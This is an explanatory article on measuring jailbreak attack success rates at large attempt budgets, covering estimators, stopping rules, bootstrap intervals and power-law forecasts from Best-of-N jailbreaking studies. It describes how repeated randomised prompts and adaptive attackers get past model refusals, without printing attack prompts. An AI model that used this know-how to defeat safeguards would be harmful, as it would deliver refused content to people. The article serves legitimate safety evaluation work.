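# Measuring jailbreak success at very large attempt budgets

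## What attack success at N attempts means

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. Developers and outside testers look for jailbreaks to find out how well a model's safeguards work, and they usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR). The ASR depends heavily on how many tries the tester allows. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply when asked again, and anyone with a short script can ask thousands of times. An attack that nearly always fails on one try can succeed on most of the requests in a test set if it is repeated thousands of times. Testers can rarely run that many tries for every model and attack, so they often have to estimate what the results would have been.

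### Requests, attempts and graders

A test starts from a set of requests, each of which is one harmful task that the model should refuse. An attempt is one prompt sent to the model for a request, together with the one response it produces. The prompt may be the request word for word or a reworked version. A grader (many papers write "judge") then labels the response as a successful jailbreak or not. People can do the grading, but at thousands of attempts per request the grader is almost always a trained classifier or another language model following written instructions.

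The budget, N, is the number of attempts the tester allows per request. The attack success rate at N attempts, written ASR@N, is the expected share of requests with at least one success in N attempts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that "attack success rate" in jailbreak testing is the fraction of attack goals that the attacker reaches, although it sounds like the fraction of attacks that succeed. These fractions can differ widely. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each of 100 requests and gets 50 successes among the 10,000 responses. The share of successful attempts is 0.5%. The attack success rate within 100 attempts is 50% if the successes fall on 50 different requests, but only 1% if they all fall on the same request.

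Counting a request as broken after one success suits an attacker who needs the harmful answer only once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as broken only if all N attempts succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is. If each of ten independent attempts has a 90% chance of success, the attacker will almost certainly succeed at least once but has only about a 35% chance of succeeding every time. As N grows, the chance of at least one success rises and the chance of succeeding every time falls, so a success rate for "ten attempts" means little unless the tester states which rule was used.

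### The curve for one request

Let θ be the per-attempt success probability: the chance that a single attempt on a given request succeeds. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − θ. If the outcome of one attempt has no effect on the next, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − θ)², and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

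1 − (1 − θ)^N

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which each attempt has a 1% chance of success (θ = 0.01). The chance of at least one success is about 60% with 90 attempts and about 98% with 400, even though the attack and the model stay the same.

When θ is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of N and θ. The attacker has an even chance of success after roughly 0.69/θ attempts, which is 69 attempts when θ is 0.01 and about 690,000 when θ is one in a million. At one in a million, a run of 10,000 attempts would succeed only about 1% of the time, so in most tests the request would look the same as one that the model can never be made to answer.

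### Averaging over many requests

Requests differ in difficulty, so each has its own θ. For a test set of K requests with probabilities θ₁ to θ_K, ASR@N is the average of the separate curves:

ASR@N = (1/K) × the sum over all requests of [1 − (1 − θᵢ)^N]

Putting the average θ into the formula for one request gives a different answer from averaging the formula's results over all requests, unless N is 1 or every request has the same θ. The table below compares two invented test sets that both have an average θ of 0.01.

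| Attempts per request | Every request at θ = 0.01 | Half at θ = 0.0199, half at θ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 90 | 60% | 42% |
| 400 | 98% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 82% |

One attempt per request is not enough to distinguish these test sets. In the mixed set, jailbreaks have succeeded on nearly all of the easier half by 400 attempts, so any further rise in the curve comes almost entirely from the harder half. At a large budget, a request's chance of being jailbroken rises more slowly as θ increases, so going from 0.01 to 0.02 adds less than going from 0 to 0.01. Averaging over a spread of θ values therefore gives a lower success rate than using the average θ for every request (Jensen's inequality).

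Measured curves have this shape. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. A fixed θ of 4.7% would give 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. Variation in θ would explain the shortfall, but so would attempts that were too similar to each other.

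An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows that the success rate over many attempts can change while the average success rate for a single attempt stays about the same. They took 100 harmful requests and two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and collected 49 responses per request at each of 49 settings. The settings included temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures θ, the chance that a single response succeeds, fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others. Over 49 attempts, those increases affected the share more than the decreases did.

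At large N, attacks have already succeeded on the easy requests, so any further rise in ASR@N depends almost entirely on the requests whose θ is close to zero, the left tail of the distribution.

### What varies between attempts

The formula treats each attempt as a draw that succeeds with probability θ. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe a chain of three steps in which an attacker produces a prompt, the model responds, and a grader labels the response. Each step can be random. The attacker may vary the wording, the model samples its words, and a language-model grader may label the same response differently if run twice. Feng and colleagues assume that every attempt runs the whole chain afresh. θ therefore depends on the combination of request, attack, model and grader, and replacing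 any of them can change it.

Rerunning only part of the chain gives a different curve. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) separates the number of wordings from the number of responses the attacker collects for each, because all responses to one wording depend on how well that wording works. If one in ten wordings of a request works 10% of the time and the rest never work, the average θ is 0.01. Ninety attempts, each with a fresh wording, succeed at least once in about 60% of cases, as before. Ninety responses to one randomly chosen wording include a success in only about 10% of cases, because nine times in ten the chosen wording never works.

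Independence means that, for a given request, every attempt has the same chance θ of success, and no attempt's outcome changes the odds of another. A long run of failures suggests to a tester who does not know θ that it is small, but does not change the next attempt's chance of success. Random variations of a request, each sent in a new conversation, come reasonably close to meeting these conditions.

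In an adaptive attack, each attempt can depend on the ones before it, because the attacker (often another language model) reads the earlier refusals and changes its approach. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested the effect of this in three scenarios where one model tries to manipulate another into breaking the rules of its task. With at most 15 attempts per contest, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the responses to them won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker without that history won none of 36. A separate comparison varied the defending model's memory. The attacker won 31 of 54 contests when the defender started afresh each time, and 17 of 54 when the defender kept the earlier exchanges.

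The samples are small, but other work also finds that successes cluster. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attacks succeeded about 13 percentage points more often when their closest match in the previous round had succeeded than when it had failed. However, adapting does not always help. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacker that learned from its failures generally did no better than independent repeats of its first step.

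ASR@N means the same thing for an adaptive attack, since a tester can count the requests broken within N attempts. But the tester can't calculate it from a fixed θ, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones, and has to run each sequence of attempts in full. Biroli excludes iterative attacks from his model for this reason, and most of the statistical methods for large budgets apply to repeated, non-adaptive attempts.

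### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Much of the current work on large budgets follows from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024). The study took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set of harmful tasks, and sent each model up to 10,000 random variations of each one. The variations changed the text superficially and left the request readable. The attack used no knowledge of the model's internals and did not adapt after failed attempts. A language model graded the responses, and attempts on a request stopped at the first success. The researchers reviewed the flagged responses by hand.

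At 10,000 attempts, the attack success rate was 89% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 41% at 100 attempts, and sending each request once, unaltered, succeeded 0.6% of the time. Both models were leading systems in 2024, but their companies have replaced them several times since, so these percentages don't indicate how a model released in late 2026 would do.

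The results from Hughes and colleagues are good evidence that θ, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies from request to request. If every request had shared one θ, an ASR of 41% at 100 attempts would have implied a θ of about 0.5%, and nearly every request would have been jailbroken within 2,000 attempts. But more than a fifth had still not been jailbroken after 10,000. Requests that took more attempts on one model also tended to take more on others. When they ranked the requests by the number of attempts each took, the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8.

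The study also gives some idea of how wording and sampling combine. When the researchers sent prompts that had worked once again, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful response 46% of the time and GPT-4o 24%. A prompt that had worked once was therefore far more likely to work than an untried one, but it still usually failed. Varying the wording was enough for the attack to keep working at temperature zero, which removes most of the model's own randomness, although this setting lowered its success rate on text requests by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

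Hughes and colleagues, who published the work at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, also tried to forecast ASR at large budgets from smaller ones. Several later studies took up that question. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), written by a group that included some of the same researchers, explains how the regular curve for a whole test set can arise from requests that each follow the simple formula above. Feng and colleagues used the variation in θ to build a forecasting method, and Biroli disputed the type of curve fitted in the earlier studies. Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues instead addressed the difficulty of comparing success rates that rest on different budgets or different graders.

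### Two sources of error

A tester who wants ASR at 10,000 attempts but can afford only 100 per request has to extrapolate. On many requests the 100 attempts will produce no success. Treating the observed rate as the true θ gives these requests a θ of zero, which amounts to predicting that they will never give way. Yet a request with a true θ of 0.001 gets through 100 attempts without a success about nine times in ten, and almost certainly gives way within 10,000. Estimates that apply the simple formula request by request therefore usually come out too low. (Pooling all the attempts into one average θ can err the other way, as in the table above.)

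The grader is the other source of error. Suppose it wrongly flags one unsuccessful response in a thousand, which would be a very good error rate for single responses. Over 10,000 attempts on a request that the model refuses every time, the grader will flag ten responses on average, and one is enough to count the request as broken. These false positives raise the measured ASR, and they raise it more as the budget grows.

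The two errors usually bias the forecast in opposite directions, so they can partly cancel. If the forecast misses rare successes but the grader counts some failures as successes, the forecast may be close to the true ASR@N by accident.

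## Estimating success from the attempts already made

Suppose a tester makes n attempts on each request in a test set, and k of the attempts on one request succeed. If N is at most n, the tester can calculate an unbiased estimate of ASR@N, meaning that the estimates would average out to the true value if the tester repeated the experiment many times. If N is larger than n, no estimate is unbiased, and the most obvious formula usually gives a figure that is too low, sometimes by a lot.

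### Budgets up to the number of attempts made

The simplest way to measure ASR@10 is to make ten attempts per request and find the share of requests with at least one success. The result is unbiased but noisy, because each request contributes only a yes or a no. A tester who has 100 attempts per request can use all of them by calculating how often ten attempts picked at random from the 100 would include a success.

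Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave a formula for this. They wanted to know how often Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved a programming problem within a given number of tries. The calculation is the same for jailbreaks:

1 − C(n − k, N) / C(n, N)

C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts out of n, and C(n − k, N) is the number of ways to choose N from the n − k failures. The second divided by the first is the probability that N attempts drawn without replacement are all failures.

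If two of five attempts succeed and the budget is two, the attempts form ten possible pairs. Three of those pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 70%. The plug-in estimator, 1 − (1 − k/n)^N, treats the observed success rate of 40% as the true θ and gives 64%. This is equivalent to drawing with replacement, which can pick the same failure twice and so overstates the chance of a pair of failures.

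The formula from Chen and colleagues is unbiased because any N of the recorded attempts are a fair run of N attempts, and include a success with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^N. The formula averages over every such set. The overlap between sets affects how noisy the average is but not its expected value. The paper also gives an algebraic proof, which weights the estimated chance of failure for each possible k by the probability of getting k successes. After cancelling, (1 − θ)^N is a common factor, and the remaining terms are the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − N attempts, which add up to one.

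Chen and colleagues collected 200 responses per problem and estimated success for budgets of up to 100. They found that the plug-in estimator was consistently too low, and still somewhat low even with more than five times as many responses as the budget. The error shrinks as the number of responses grows, so if two testers use this estimator on the same model and attack, the one who made more attempts will tend to get a higher estimate.

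The unbiased estimate gets noisier as N approaches n. A request with one success in 100 attempts gets an estimate of N/100, which is 10% for a budget of ten and 100% for a budget of 100. When N equals n, there is only one set to draw, so each request again counts only as a success or a failure. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, applied the same averaging to repeated runs of coding agents and noticed a related weakness. With four recorded attempts per task, the last step of the curve, from three attempts to four, depends entirely on the tasks with exactly one success. Tasks with none stay at zero, and tasks with two or more have already reached 100%. The same is true of the last step for any n, so a few requests can determine the slope at the end of the curve, where a tester would want to start extrapolating.

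### Budgets beyond the number of attempts made

The unbiased formula is undefined when the attempt budget exceeds the number of recorded attempts, because it is impossible to draw 1,000 attempts without replacement from a record of 100. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points this out, and Feng and colleagues set the formula aside for the same reason.

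When N is larger than n, no estimate that depends only on k can be unbiased for every θ. The expected value of any such estimate is a polynomial in θ of degree at most n, while the quantity the tester wants, 1 − (1 − θ)^N, is a polynomial of degree N. The tester has to accept some bias or add an assumption about what θ is likely to be.

The plug-in estimator works for any N, but it is biased downward. This is again due to Jensen's inequality, but here θ is fixed and the observed rate k/n varies around it by chance. Overestimating θ raises the prediction by less than underestimating θ by the same amount lowers it, so the average prediction is too low.

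The effect is severe when successes are rare. For a request with θ = 0.001, the true chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63.2%. A tester who makes 100 attempts will see no success about 90% of the time, and the plug-in estimate is then zero for any number of attempts. Most of the remaining runs contain exactly one success. The observed rate is then 1%, ten times the true θ, and the estimate for 1,000 attempts is above 99.9%. The estimates average about 9.5% over all runs, and none is close to 63%.

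More attempts reduce the bias slowly:

| Attempts made (n) | Chance of seeing no success | Average plug-in estimate for 1,000 attempts (truth: 63.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 47% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 60% |

In the middle row, the plug-in estimate is 16 percentage points too low on average, even though the tester has made all 1,000 attempts. Counting the requests with at least one success would have given an unbiased estimate.

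Testing more requests doesn't reduce the shortfall. If every request had a θ of 0.001, the average of their plug-in estimates would approach 9.5% as the test set grew. In a real test set the shortfall is smaller, because many requests are easy enough that any method would give estimates close to 100%. The shortfall comes mainly from requests whose θ lies roughly between 1/N and 1/n, which usually produce no success in the sample but often would within the budget. Feng and colleagues found that plug-in estimates of ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts were too low by an average of 12 percentage points across several combinations of attack, model and grader.

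### When no attempt succeeds

If a request has no successes in n attempts, θ may be zero, or the tester may have been unlucky. The usual upper limit on θ is the largest value that would still produce no successes 5% of the time. Solving (1 − θ)^n = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, often called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials with no harmful results.

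After 100 attempts without a success, the upper bound on θ is about 3%. If θ is 3%, at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed, but θ could also be zero, in which case none would. The 100 failures are therefore almost no help in predicting the result of 1,000 attempts.

Putting the bound on θ into the formula for one request bounds the chance of success within N attempts at 1 − 0.05^(N/n). When N equals n, this bound is 95%, so a clean run can't rule out a very high chance of success in a second run of the same length. To show that the chance of success within N attempts is below 5%, a tester would need about 58 times N clean attempts, or about 58,000 for a budget of 1,000.

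Kaur reaches a similar result by asking how much a run of trials without harm should change someone's beliefs. If the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 trials without harm multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely at first would still give the higher one a probability of about 43%.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the exact two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives a slightly different bound. With no successes, the interval's lower end is zero. At 95% confidence, it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

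Finding no successes across an entire test set is much more informative than finding none on a single request. If a tester makes 100 attempts on each of 159 requests and all 15,900 fail, the highest ASR@N consistent with that result, at the same 95% level, is 1 − 0.05^(N/15,900), assuming all attempts are independent. (The worst case is the one in which every request has the same small θ.) The bound is about 2% for 100 attempts per request, 17% for 1,000 and 85% for 10,000. The result therefore supports a fairly strong claim at ten times the tested budget, but a very weak one at 100 times. The calculation doesn't work if the tester leaves out the requests that were jailbroken and applies it only to the rest, because the rest were selected for having no successes.

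When some requests have been broken and others haven't, it helps to record each unbroken one as "more than 100 attempts" instead of "never". *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) takes this approach, which comes from medical studies where some patients are still alive when the study ends. Statisticians call such observations censored. Recording requests this way avoids treating θ as zero, but it doesn't show how many more attempts each unbroken request would have taken to break.

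### Stopping at the first success

Many tests stop making attempts on a request after the first success. This saves a lot of money, since an easy request may take two attempts instead of the 10,000 in a full run. But it changes what the tester can infer about θ from the record.

If a run ends at its first success, on attempt T, the simple estimate of the per-attempt success rate θ is 1/T, which is biased upward. Its expected value is −θ ln θ / (1 − θ), which for θ = 0.01 is about 0.047, nearly five times the true value. The median estimate is much closer, at about 0.014, because half of all runs end by attempt 69. Most of the bias comes from a few very short runs. One run in a hundred succeeds on the first attempt and gives an estimate of 1. Fewer than a tenth of runs end within ten attempts, but they account for about 60% of the average.

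The bias arises because the last attempt in the record is always a success. If the tester instead waits for m successes, where m is at least two, and the last of them comes on attempt T, then

(m − 1) / (T − 1)

is an unbiased estimate of θ. It leaves out the final attempt, whose result the stopping rule guaranteed, and uses the success rate in the attempts before it. If the second success comes on attempt 201, the estimate is 1/200, or 0.5%. Statisticians call the procedure inverse binomial sampling, and Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, credits it to Haldane in 1945. Among unbiased estimates based on this stopping rule, it has the lowest variance.

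The method has another advantage for rare events. Mendo notes that, under certain conditions, a tester who waits for three or more successes can guarantee that the estimate is within a chosen factor of θ at a given level of confidence, however small θ is. A tester who makes a fixed number of attempts can't guarantee this, because if θ is small enough there will be no successes to count. The drawback is that the number of attempts has no limit. Waiting for m successes takes m/θ attempts on average, or 2,000 when m is two and θ is 0.001. If the tester stops at some maximum, the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, and the hardest requests will still have no estimate.

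Even an unbiased estimate of θ gives a biased estimate of ASR@N, because the tester has to put it into a curved formula and Jensen's inequality applies as before. Waiting for more successes reduces this bias by making the estimate of θ less variable.

The grader also matters more when tests stop early. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the grader's label determines when to stop, changing the grader can change which responses the model generates. A false positive can end a run before a real success can occur.

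### Resampling runs that stopped early

Stopped runs still give an unbiased curve for budgets up to the maximum number of attempts. For each budget N, the tester calculates the share of requests whose first success came at or before attempt N. Reshuffling the attempts to smooth this curve causes problems.

Shuffling is harmless if the tester made all n attempts on every request, since averaging over many shuffles gives the unbiased estimate from Chen and colleagues. But if the tester stopped at the first success, the record contains T − 1 failures followed by one success. A shuffle is equally likely to put that success in any of the T positions, so it can only move the success earlier or leave it last. For a budget N smaller than T, the shuffled record includes a success within N attempts with probability N/T, although the real run had none by then. The resampled curve is therefore too high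 for every budget below the maximum.

For a request with θ = 0.01 and a maximum of 10,000 attempts, the errors are large:

| Budget | True chance of success | Average after shuffling stopped runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 27% |
| 100 | 63% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The estimate for a budget of one is again the average of 1/T. The error disappears at the maximum budget, because a success counts wherever it falls in the shuffled record. The estimated curve therefore starts too high and ends at the right value, which makes it flatter than the true curve. A tester who extends its slope to larger budgets will tend to underestimate further success.

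In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes and colleagues stopped each run at its first success. They then drew from the stopped records without replacement, repeated this 100 times and plotted the average. The 78% they report for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 10,000 attempts is a direct count, 124 of 159 requests. The 41% at 100 attempts must be an average over shuffles, because the exact figure in their cost table, 41.19%, would be about 65.5 requests. The 41% is therefore probably too high, but even a true figure of only 20% would still be evidence that θ varies between requests.

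Feng and colleagues describe the method differently. They say their plug-in baseline matches the approximation that Hughes and colleagues used to estimate ASR@N from runs that stopped at the first success. But the forecasting appendix of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* shows that the main curves were not made this way. The standard procedure is the drawing without replacement, and the plug-in arithmetic appears only in a modified version, which Hughes and colleagues introduced because their forecasts were too low.

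The modified version estimates θ as 1/T for each broken request. A program then simulates new runs by drawing the number of the first successful attempt from a geometric distribution, which describes how many independent tries it takes to get a success. Over many simulated runs, the share that succeed within N attempts approaches 1 − (1 − 1/T)^N, which is the plug-in formula with one success in T attempts.

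The plug-in estimator gives unbroken requests a θ of zero. In the modified version, Hughes and colleagues instead gave each of them a random θ between the lowest value they had estimated for any broken request and about one-thirtieth of that value. They tuned the width of this range on a separate run with GPT-4o mini so that the curve from a short run would match the curve from a longer one. The range is an assumption that the records of the unbroken requests cannot confirm.

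So the description from Feng and colleagues doesn't quite fit either version, but it does capture the weakness that matters most at large budgets. Both the standard procedure and the plug-in estimator treat a request as impossible to jailbreak if every attempt so far has failed.

### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap is the most common way to put a margin of error on these estimates. It treats the data as a stand-in for the larger population they came from. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which the tester draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so that some requests appear more than once and others not at all. The tester calculates the success rate for the new set and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these rates are the ends of a 95% interval.

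The tester has to decide whether to redraw the attempts, the requests, or both. Results vary because each attempt is partly random and because a different set of requests would have been easier or harder. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) names both sources of variation but redraws only the attempts within each task, because all its experiments use the same tasks. That is reasonable for comparing systems on one fixed list, but the resulting interval doesn't show how the systems would do on other tasks of the same kind.

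For jailbreaks, the choice of requests can easily be a larger source of error than the randomness of the attempts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, consider a model that always gives the same response to the same prompt, and suppose that 75 of 150 prompts succeed. Repeating the attempts would give the same result every time, so an interval based only on the attempts would run from 50% to 50%. Accounting for the choice of prompts widens the interval to 41.7% to 58.3%.

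The error bars from Hughes and colleagues have the same limitation, since they show the spread between shuffles of the same 159 requests. At 10,000 attempts, every shuffle gives the same count, so the spread is zero. If the 159 requests are a random sample of a larger population, the uncertainty range for the 78% success rate is about 71% to 84%.

Resampling whole requests, each with its complete record of attempts, accounts for both sources of uncertainty, because each record already includes the luck of its attempts. Huang resamples tasks this way 20,000 times. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, resamples prompts, because several responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence about prompts in general.

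Redrawing the attempts within each request as well brings back the plug-in bias. Suppose one of 100 attempts succeeded. The unbiased estimate for a budget of 100 is 100%. If the tester redraws the 100 attempts with replacement, the single success is missing from about 37% of the redraws, so the average estimate falls to 63%, the same value the plug-in formula gives.

A bootstrap interval also can't correct a biased estimate. If 159 requests all have a θ of 0.001 and each gets 100 attempts, about 15 of them will show a success, and the plug-in estimate of ASR@1,000 will be around 9.5%. Redrawing the requests gives an interval from roughly 5% to 14%, but the true value is 63%. The interval describes how much the estimate would change with other requests of the same kind, and all of those estimates would be too low.

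The bootstrap fails most obviously when there are no successes. Every resample then also has no successes, so the interval is [0, 0], which taken literally means the attack is certain never to work. An exact interval for 159 requests with no successes runs from zero to about 2.3%, and it applies only to the budget tested.

Small test sets can make intervals unreliable even when there are some successes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that bootstrap intervals performed poorly on evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, and that Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical ones were much more reliable. For a budget of N attempts, where N is at most n, a tester can avoid the bootstrap by counting the requests that succeeded within N attempts and calculating a Clopper-Pearson interval for their share of the test set. For larger budgets this count isn't available, so any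 interval depends on the tester's assumptions about the requests that haven't yet succeeded.

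## Extrapolating with a straight line on log axes

The oldest way to forecast ASR at larger attempt budgets is to extend the curve for the whole test set, without modeling individual requests. If a transformation makes the curve nearly straight, the tester can fit a line to the results at small budgets and extend it to predict ASR at a large one.

### Fitting the line

Hughes and colleagues used the formula

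−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

where log is the natural logarithm. Taking logarithms of both sides turns it into a straight line with slope −b:

log(−log(ASR@N)) = log a − b log N

The tester first estimates ASR@N at a range of budgets up to n and converts each estimate to −log(ASR). An ASR of 50% becomes 0.693, and an ASR of 100% becomes zero. Linear regression of the logarithm of these values on log N then gives a and b. To forecast ASR at a larger budget, the tester puts the new N into ASR@N = exp(−aN^(−b)). The method works only with some successes and some failures, because the double logarithm is undefined when ASR is 0% or 100%.

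In a regression on every budget from 1 to 1,000, 90% of the points would be at budgets above 100, so the fit would mostly reflect the end of the curve. Hughes and colleagues avoided this by spacing the budgets evenly on the log axis. They also left out the first five points.

The parameter a is the line's value of −log(ASR) at one attempt. If a is 3, the line starts at an ASR of about 5%, which may differ from the true single-attempt rate. The parameter b controls how fast −log(ASR) shrinks as N grows. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies −log(ASR) by 10^(−b), so a b of 0.3 halves it. Hughes and colleagues used these values of a and b as starting points for their regression. They give an ASR of 5% at one attempt, 22% at ten, 47% at 100, 69% at 1,000 and 83% at 10,000.

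Hughes and colleagues found that the slope b was similar for many models, while a varied a lot. But Feng and colleagues report that the slope varies substantially between combinations of attack, model and grader, so a tester can't safely reuse b from someone else's experiment.

For example, the published ASR for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41.19% at 100 attempts and 62.70% at 1,000, so −log(ASR) fell from 0.887 to 0.467, a factor of 0.526. The line through these two points has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. Extending it to 10,000 attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by 0.526 again, to 0.246, for a predicted ASR of 78.2%. The measured ASR was 78.0%.

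This does not count as a forecast and overstates the accuracy of the extrapolation, because the figures for 100 and 1,000 attempts come from reshuffling the full run and so include some successes from later attempts.

### The forecasting test

For a fairer test, Hughes and colleagues fitted lines to only the first 1,000 attempts, one line for each of 100 reshuffled runs, and averaged the predictions. The table gives the average error for each type of input.

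| Input | Budget forecast | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10,000 | 4.4 |
| Images | 7,200 | 6.3 |
| Audio | 7,200 | 2.5 |

These forecasts are useful, but their errors are not small compared with the rise in ASR that remained to be predicted. On the six text models for which Hughes and colleagues published detailed figures, ASR rose by about 15 percentage points on average between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. The true rise was probably larger, because reshuffling inflates the ASR at 1,000 attempts. The test also covers at most a tenfold increase in budget, so it is weak evidence of how well a line fitted at 100 attempts would predict ASR at 100,000.

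Forecasts were accurate for models with a low final ASR, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but consistently too low for models with a high final ASR. On GPT-4o, −log(ASR) curved slightly downwards instead of following the line, so the attack improved faster than the formula predicts. Hughes and colleagues attribute part of the error to their resampling, which treated unbroken requests as impossible to jailbreak. The flattening caused by reshuffling stopped runs would also lower the forecast.

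The modified resampling, which assigned small random probabilities to requests the attack had not broken, cut the forecast error from 5.0 to 3.3 percentage points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But with image inputs it overestimated ASR by 32 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The range of probabilities had been tuned on GPT-4o mini, which is much easier to jailbreak, and was far too high for models that resisted the attack well.

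Human review distorted some of the curves too. Each run stopped at a flagged response, and the researchers didn't resume it if a reviewer rejected that response. They blame this for the apparent plateaus of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at large budgets.

### Two different power laws

Other studies fit a power law to the unbroken share, 1 − ASR, instead of −log(ASR). *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives one for the average chance of failure on coding and maths problems after many tries, and Feng and colleagues do the same for jailbreaks. In both, the power law comes from how θ varies between requests.

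Feng and colleagues point out that the two forms are equivalent when ASR is close to 1. If x is the unbroken share, then −log(ASR) = −log(1 − x) = x + x²/2 + x³/3 + …, and the terms after x are negligible when x is small. At an ASR of 95%, −log(ASR) is 0.051 and the unbroken share is 0.05. At 50%, they are 0.693 and 0.5, and at 5% they are 3.0 and 0.95. A curve that is exactly straight in one form therefore bends in the other, and it bends most where success rates are low.

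The choice of formula can change a forecast by several points. The table uses each formula to extend a line through the published figures for 100 and 1,000 attempts. As in the earlier example, reshuffling makes the predictions match the measured figures more closely than a real forecast would, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two formulas' predictions from the same data.

| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 from a line on −log(ASR) | ASR@10,000 from a line on 1 − ASR | Measured ASR@10,000 |
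|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 50.8% | 44.2% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.2% | 76.3% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% | 87.1% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.3% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 93.7% | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The forecasts differ by 6.6 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro but by about half a point for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus. A tester who reports "a power law with exponent 0.3" needs to state which quantity the power law describes, especially for a model that resists most attacks.

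### Objections to the regression

Kazdan and colleagues raised four objections to this kind of regression in October 2025. Two are about the statistics of the fit, and the other two are about whether the curve is a straight line.

Linear regression normally assumes that each point is independent evidence, but all the points on an ASR curve come from the same attempts. For one request with k successes in n attempts, the unbiased estimates for all budgets depend only on k. A hundred points on the curve therefore contain much less information than a hundred independent measurements. This makes the usual standard errors far too small, though it doesn't necessarily bias the line. The error bars from Hughes and colleagues are probably too narrow as well, because they show only the spread between reshuffled runs.

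Some points are also noisier than others. Kazdan and colleagues show that, for one request and n attempts, the variance of the estimate is θ(1 − θ)/n at a budget of one and (1 − θ)^n − (1 − θ)^(2n) at a budget of n. With θ = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point at a budget of one and 48 points at a budget of 100. Averaging over 159 such requests shrinks both, but on the axes used for the fit, the last point is still nearly eight times as noisy as the first. Ordinary regression gives all the points equal weight. Weighting them by their precision would reduce the effect of the noise, but the forecast would then depend more on the smallest budgets, which are the furthest from the one the tester wants to predict.

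A more basic problem is that the curve may not follow a power law at all. Biroli tested this in 2026 by measuring the local exponent, which is how steeply the unbroken share falls on log axes at a given budget. A true power law has the same exponent everywhere. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the exponent kept rising:

| Attempts | Local exponent, Granite grader | Local exponent, HarmBench grader |
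|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

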